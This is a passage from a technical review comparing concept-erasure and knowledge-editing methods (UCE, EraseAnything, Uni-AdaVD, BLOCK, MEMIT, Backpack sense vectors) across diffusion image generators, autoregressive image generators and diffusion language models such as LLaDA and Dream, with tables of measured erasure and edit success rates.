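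The text vectors therefore change as they pass through the network. In ordinary cross-attention, layer $l$ computes its values from the text encoder's output $c_i$, which is the same for every layer. In joint attention, each layer receives its own version:

$$v_i^{(l)}=W_v^{(l)}c_i\quad\text{(cross-attention)},\qquad v_i^{(l)}=W_v^{(l)}c_i^{(l)}\quad\text{(joint attention)}$$

Only the first block receives text vectors that depend on the prompt alone. The text vectors $c_i^{(l)}$ that later blocks receive also depend on the partly denoised image and the denoising step.

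An edit such as UCE is weaker when the text vectors change from block to block. If an editor computes the key for "Van Gogh" from the text encoder's output, the edit fits the first block, but in later blocks its effect is proportional to the overlap between the current text vector and that key. An editor could record the text vectors at each block and solve for each matrix separately, but the key would have to be an average because these vectors vary between pictures and between steps. The concept can also reach the picture in an early block and return to the text vectors from there.

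The text encoder adds to the problem. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens in the encoded prompt carry a concept by setting the value vectors of some tokens to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the tokens that describe the subject removed Snoopy. For nudity, zeroing the end-of-text tokens, where information from the whole prompt accumulates, had more effect. In Flux, which uses the T5 encoder, neither change reliably removed the concept because T5 spreads a concept across all the tokens. This also explains LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd.

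Zhou and colleagues also compared the roles of keys and values in Flux. When they swapped the value vectors between a prompt for a cat and one for a dog, each prompt produced the other animal. Swapping the keys changed little, which makes sense because keys affect only how much each word contributes to attention, and two animals in the same place in a sentence probably contribute about equally. UCE changes both the key and value matrices, but the example suggests that most of its effect comes from the values. However, this is a single illustrated pair, and keys may matter more for prompts with several objects.

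The next table shows how well different methods remove nudity. Each figure is the percentage of the unedited model's nudity detections that remained, calculated from the counts that Zhou and colleagues report. Switti, in the last column, is an autoregressive image generator.

| Method | Training needed | SD 1.4 | Flux | SD 3 | Switti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | no | 14 | 35 | 37 | 56 |
| RECE | no | 10 | 33 | 31 | – |
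| SAFREE | no, acts at run time | 14 | 36 | 23 | 63 |
| AdaVD | no, acts at run time | 23 | 63 | 21 | 70 |
| Uni-AdaVD | no, acts at run time | 6 | 32 | 17 | 36 |
| ESD | yes | 20 | 82 | 55 | – |
| Concept Ablation | yes | 66 | 81 | 60 | – |
| SPM | yes | 30 | 71 | 66 | 69 |
| EraseAnything | yes | – | 27 | 11 | – |

UCE left two and a half times as much nudity in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But ESD, which fine-tunes the model, left four times as much in Flux and about two and a half times as much in Stable Diffusion 3. Joint attention therefore doesn't seem to be a particular problem for closed-form edits. Methods designed for older models generally work less well on the newer ones, which are also larger and have different text encoders.

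EraseAnything, which was made for this architecture and trains low-rank adapters, was the most effective method in both joint-attention models. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to video and explains one reason older methods transfer badly. Many of them choose which concepts to protect by comparing word vectors, but T5's vectors describe the whole sentence, so similarity between them is a poor guide. EraseAnything++ uses a language model to choose the protected concepts instead. During training, it computes one update that weakens the target and another that preserves the protected concepts. If they conflict by more than a set tolerance, it corrects the erasing update to limit the harm to the protected concepts. This correction plays the same role as the protected sum in UCE, but EraseAnything++ has to approach its solution by gradient descent.

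### Editing the values or the entrance

Uni-AdaVD follows from the experiment with the cat and the dog. It leaves the weights unchanged and projects the concept's direction out of each text value while the model runs. It removes more from values that closely resemble the concept, so loosely related words lose less. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for this separately for each layer. For T5, they average over all the concept's tokens to get its vector, because no single token represents it well. In Flux, the method acts only in the blocks that keep text and image values separate, because later blocks mix the two too closely.

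In Flux, Uni-AdaVD removed only slightly more nudity than UCE, but it did less harm to ordinary pictures, with an FID of 24.2 compared with 27.0 for UCE. Like other run-time methods, it offers no protection once someone has the weights. Because its strength adapts to each word, an editor can't fold it exactly into the value matrices.

BLOCK, a method described in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, acts on a required matrix that comes before joint attention. The matrix belongs to a small layer that modern image models use to convert the text encoder's output into a form the image network can use. BLOCK replaces this layer with a *transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output as a sum of sparse features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it replaces the layer instead of decomposing the layer's output. The image network needs no training.

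To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the 32 features that are active for each of the concept's tokens. It then rewrites these features' vectors so that together they produce the output for an empty prompt. Suppose that only two features are active at a time. The concept activates features A and B with strengths 2 and 4, and the empty prompt activates C and D with strengths 1 and 6. BLOCK replaces A's vector with half of C's vector, $w_C$, and B's vector with 1.5 times D's vector, $w_D$. The concept's token now gives $2\times0.5\,w_C+4\times1.5\,w_D=w_C+6w_D$, which is the empty prompt's output. The match is exact only at these strengths, and any other concept that uses A or B changes too.

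The BLOCK study scores edits by how often a vision-language model, used as a judge, fails to recognise the erased concept. This inflates the scores for style edits in Flux, because the judge recognised the requested style in only 32% of pictures from the unedited model. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 68%. The table below gives the percentage of pictures in which the judge recognised the concept, so lower figures mean better erasure. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use joint attention, and the two sizes of Infinity are autoregressive.

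| Model | Concept | Unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 | style | 62 | 59 | 38 | 30 |
| Flux | style | 32 | 34 | 33 | 11 |
| Infinity-2B | style | 39 | 19 | 31 | 13 |
| Infinity-8B | style | 63 | 20 | 23 | 15 |
| SD 3.5 | object | 94 | 62 | 16 | 32 |
| Flux | object | 95 | 64 | 13 | 7 |
| Infinity-2B | object | 96 | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Infinity-8B | object | 96 | 11 | 25 | 10 |

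Neither closed-form editor had any visible effect on styles in Flux. But UCE removed objects well in both joint-attention models, and did so better than BLOCK in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A stable key therefore helps but isn't necessary. Perhaps an object's name has most of its effect in the first blocks, before the text vectors have changed much, while a style depends on many blocks, but nobody has tested this directly.

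The results for nudity are less consistent. On Flux, the BLOCK study found that 29% of the original detections remained after UCE, 25% after BLOCK and 33% after EraseAnything. Zhou and colleagues, however, had ranked EraseAnything above UCE, so small differences between these methods are unreliable.

BLOCK depends on the concept passing through the layer it replaces. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes this layer as a bottleneck for all information from the prompt. In the diffusion models, however, the layer works on a pooled representation, a summary of the whole prompt, while joint attention also receives a vector for each token. If those vectors bypass the layer, they could carry a concept past the edit. That might be why styles remained recognisable in 30% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures.

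The features also need suitable training data. When only five of the ten test styles were included in training the transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5, the judge still recognised 47% of the pictures in the excluded styles after erasure, compared with 29% for the included styles. Training takes about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 11 for Infinity-2B. Each concept then takes about a second, but every picture takes up to 0.6 seconds longer to generate, whereas UCE adds no delay.

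The BLOCK study calls the edit persistent even against someone who has the weights, because removing the transcoder would break the model. This holds if they have only the edited model, but if the original model is open, anyone can download it and put the old layer back.

A few layers can control a specific feature of an image even in a model with joint attention. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that determine the words drawn in an image, such as the writing on a sign. LocoGen's test, which gives some layers a different prompt, doesn't work with joint attention because later layers receive text vectors that earlier layers have changed. Instead, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt, saved the text keys and values at one layer, and copied them into the run for the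 first prompt.

In Stable Diffusion 3, one of the 24 layers strongly affected the writing in images, and the matrices involved make up 0.23% of the model's parameters. On a 0-to-1 score for matching characters, similarity to the original word fell from 0.54 to 0.27 and similarity to the new word rose from 0.23 to 0.33, so the layer clearly influences the writing but doesn't fully control it. The same approach found three layers in SDXL and one in DeepFloyd, where Basu and colleagues had found no fixed location for styles or objects. How localized the control is may therefore depend on the kind of content as much as on the architecture.

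Image-editing tools have also had to adapt. MasaCtrl, an older method, reuses a picture's self-attention keys and values to keep the subject recognisably the same while its pose or shape changes. In *AttnRouter*, Li and Ye (2026) found that MasaCtrl scored 31% below an unmodified joint-attention model. Joint attention has no separate self-attention layers for MasaCtrl to use, and the keys and values MasaCtrl saves already reflect the prompt of the run that produced them.

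### Language models trained by diffusion

LLaDA and Dream are language models that generate text by a form of diffusion. They start with an answer made entirely of mask tokens. At each step, the model predicts every masked token, fills in those it is most confident about, and leaves the rest for later steps. Attention runs in both directions, so each prediction can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The prompt and the answer still share one residual stream, without cross-attention.

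Stable Diffusion may be easy to edit because it was trained by diffusion or because it has a separate path for text. LLaDA and Dream are language models trained by diffusion without a separate text path, so they should be easier to edit than ordinary language models if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares LLaDA with a Llama 3 model of the same size, and Dream with Qwen2.5, whose weights were used to initialize Dream. In all four models, causal tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair recalled equally well. MEMIT edits to LLaDA and Dream also worked best at that token and in roughly those layers.

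The results of editing differed even though the location was the same. The table gives the percentage of successful edits by the number of tokens in the new answer, with 200 facts per pair of models at each length.

| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 99 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 97 | 47 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 95 | 34 |

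CounterFact, the usual test, hides this failure because nearly all its answers are one token long.

The cause is how MEMIT searches for the new value. Suppose an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to Inter Miami. MEMIT looks for a vector that makes the model predict "Inter" and "Miami" while both are masked. But when the model generates its answer, it may fill in "Inter" first and then have to predict "Miami" with "Inter" visible, which the search never covered. An ordinary language model doesn't have this problem because it predicts each token from the ones before it, both during the search and when it generates text.

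The researchers checked this on LLaDA using edits after which the model predicted every token of the answer correctly from the fully masked state. When they then revealed the correct first token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length of the answer. Accumulated mistakes can't explain this result, because the model hadn't made any at that point.

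Their remedy is to reveal a random selection of the answer's tokens at each step of the search, so that the vector has to work in many partly finished states. For four-token answers, this raised success from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. AlphaEdit's success rate in LLaDA rose even more, from 34% to 91%. Paraphrased prompts remained harder. With the remedy, four-token MEMIT edits succeeded on 36% of them in LLaDA and 60% in Dream.

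This problem would be worse for concept edits than for edits to facts, because ConceptEdit's definitions average 13 tokens. The tests stop at four tokens, so the remedy's effect on whole definitions is unknown.

The key is also less stable in these models. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced how LLaDA retrieves a fact. Restoring the first attention layer at the subject recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, the first attention layer kept 84% of its effect. This layer evidently mainly copies the question into the subject's vector before the MLP layers retrieve the answer.

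In GPT-J, the subject's vector can't depend on the words after the subject, whereas in LLaDA it already contains part of the question. An edit to LLaDA based on one sentence therefore fits that sentence's wording, and a paraphrase produces a somewhat different key.

Guo and colleagues address this by using many keys. Their Multi-View Edit makes versions of a single statement, some with 40% or 70% of the relation's tokens masked and others with extra text before and after the statement. It then averages the keys and searches for one value that gives the right answer in every version. Compared with an edit that used the extra text but didn't mask the relation, Multi-View Edit raised success on paraphrases from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream. Specificity on similar subjects rose from 57.1% to 73.7% in LLaDA but fell from 74.5% to 73.0% in Dream.

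Attention in both directions also makes reversed questions easier to edit. Multi-View Edit can hide the subject, show the new object and install a second key at the object. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, while editing only the forward direction left accuracy almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues cite published results in which editors for ordinary language models gain less than three points on this test. Reversed questions matter for editing concepts because a concept such as Harry Potter is the subject of some facts and the answer in others.

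ROME's formula, on which Multi-View Edit builds, helps explain these gains. A query activates the edit in proportion to the overlap between its key and the average key, with full effect when the two match. For reversed questions in LLaDA, the activated fraction was 0.08 with a forward key alone, 0.56 once the edit included a reverse key, and 0.61 with all versions. It was only 0.03 for prompts about other subjects, so the wider edit still had little effect on them.

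Free answers improved much less. Guo and colleagues reworded questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing. After a Multi-View Edit, 25.5% of LLaDA's answers and 39.3% of Dream's were at least partly correct.

Dream may have inherited its reliance on early attention at the subject from Qwen2.5, whose weights it started from. Choe and colleagues had already found this pattern in Qwen, which predicts one token at a time. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it is better evidence that diffusion training can produce the pattern, although Guo and colleagues present Dream as independent confirmation of the mechanism in LLaDA.

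Diffusion training doesn't make a language model easy to edit. LLaDA and Dream, which are trained this way, need the same search for a value as ordinary language models, in the same layers. They also need extra measures to handle longer answers and different wordings. Their advantage is that they can access a fact from both ends, because their attention runs in both directions.

### Image generators that predict tokens

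Autoregressive image generators are the opposite case, since they have a separate path for text but don't remove noise. Infinity and Switti predict the tokens of a small, coarse image and then those of progressively larger ones, with text still entering through cross-attention. ESD and similar methods can't be applied to them directly because their training objective involves predicted noise. UCE and LocoEdit need only the key and value matrices, so both transfer.

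LocoEdit shows the clearest contrast between models. It cut recognition of erased objects from 96% to between 11% and 14% in Infinity, but left it above 60% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layers. LocoEdit's usual test for finding which layers matter doesn't work with the joint attention in those two models, so the researchers had to switch layers off instead.

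UCE doesn't follow the same pattern. It removed objects less thoroughly from Infinity than from the joint-attention models. In Switti, it left 56% of nudity detections, but this percentage is imprecise because the unedited model produced only 86 detections.

The edits to Infinity also did more damage. After LocoEdit or UCE erased one object from Infinity-8B, the judge recognised other objects in about 70% of pictures, compared with 96% before editing. With BLOCK, the figure stayed at 96%. When the researchers erased up to ten styles one after another, the closed-form editors deteriorated sharply in all the models tested, while BLOCK declined gradually.

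Together with the results for LLaDA and Dream, this suggests that whether an editing method works depends more on how text enters the model than on how the model was trained. Closed-form editors written for diffusion models can work on an autoregressive generator with cross-attention, while diffusion models without cross-attention usually require new methods. These models also differ in size, text encoder and training data, which could also explain the results. Edits can still fail in models with cross-attention. UCE, for example, barely weakened Van Gogh's style in SDXL. A separate path for text makes it possible to compute an edit in closed form, but the concept may survive elsewhere in the network.

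### Language models with built-in concept slots

Some researchers have built the point of control into a language model from the start. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give each word in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, called *sense vectors*. In training, these come to represent different aspects of the word. A transformer reads the text and decides how much weight each sense should have, and the prediction comes from the weighted sum:

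$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\sum_{s=1}^{16}\alpha_{ijs}\,u_s(x_j)$$

Here $u_s(x_j)$ is sense $s$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ijs}$ is its weight when the model predicts the word after position $i$. The unembedding matrix turns $o_i$ directly into scores for the next word.

This design comes close to having all four properties. The sense vectors don't depend on context, so the key is perfectly stable. The vectors combine additively, and no later layer can rebuild what an editor removes. Subtracting a direction from a sense has the same effect on the next word's scores in every context, except that its size varies with the sense's weight. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the part of MacBook's sense vectors that pointed to Apple with one that pointed to HP, and the model began writing about the MacBook as an HP product. They also reduced gender bias by scaling down a single sense for names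 of professions.

A Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the prediction error of an ordinary transformer with 124 million. Both are tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how many extra parameters a large Backpack would need.

Backpacks also assign senses to words rather than concepts. Editing the concept of golf would involve the senses of "fairway", "birdie", "club" and many other words, and "Harry Potter" spans at least two tokens. The transformer that chooses the weights is still an ordinary network and may encode a good deal of information about golf. Although an editor can be sure what a sense adds to the output, they may not have found every sense through which the concept can appear.

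In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024), Hewitt, Chen and colleagues tested whether the slots help in practice by giving the model one simple example of each desired change and evaluating it on more complicated texts. Training about ten selected sense vectors per example improved results by 4.8% in one comparison, while other ways of fine-tuning the Backpack gained 0.3%. Because this method uses gradient descent, the result is evidence for editing sense vectors, but not for doing so with a closed-form edit.

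A *concept bottleneck* is a layer in which chosen units stand for named concepts, such as a positive tone or a topic, instead of words. The model has to pass its internal vector through this layer, and an editor can raise or lower the units. A bottleneck made only of named concepts would leave out most of what a model needs to write fluent text, so *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second set of units without names. Information about the named concepts could also pass through these unnamed units, so training penalises it there.

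Steerling-8B, a language model released in 2026 by Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has the same problem at a larger scale. It divides each internal vector into named concepts, concepts found during training, and a remainder. An editor can't directly control what the remainder carries, so a concept can be missing from its assigned part of the vector and still affect the text. Guide Labs says that users can suppress a concept without retraining and that the model performs about as well as others trained on several times more data, but these are the developer's own claims.

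None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the additive stream, because every transformer discussed here has one. Its limits are clearer in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. Before adding each layer's output to the stream, these models rescale it by amounts that depend on the denoising step and the prompt. An editor can still project a direction out of the stream while the model runs, but no fixed change to the output matrices would have exactly the same effect.

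The table brings together the main edit points and results.

| Architecture | Available edit point | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with cross-attention (SD 1.4) | Key and value matrices that read the prompt | UCE left 14% of nudity detections |
| Diffusion with joint attention (SD 3, Flux) | Text key and value matrices, or text values at run time | UCE left 35% to 37% of nudity detections; Uni-AdaVD left 17% to 32% |
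| Joint attention with a transcoder (Flux) | Layer between the text encoder and the image network | BLOCK cut recognition of erased styles from 32% to 11% |
| Autoregressive image generator (Infinity-8B) | Cross-attention key and value matrices | LocoEdit cut recognition of erased objects from 96% to 11%, and of other objects to 71% |
| Autoregressive language model (Llama 3) | Early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token | 98% of one-token edits and 89% of four-token edits succeeded |
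| Diffusion language model (LLaDA) | The same MLP layers and token | 92% of one-token edits and 27% of four-token edits succeeded; the remedy raised the latter to 73% |
| Backpack language model | Sense vectors of each word | 4.8% improvement in one comparison, against 0.3% for other fine-tuning; needs 170 million parameters to match 124 million |
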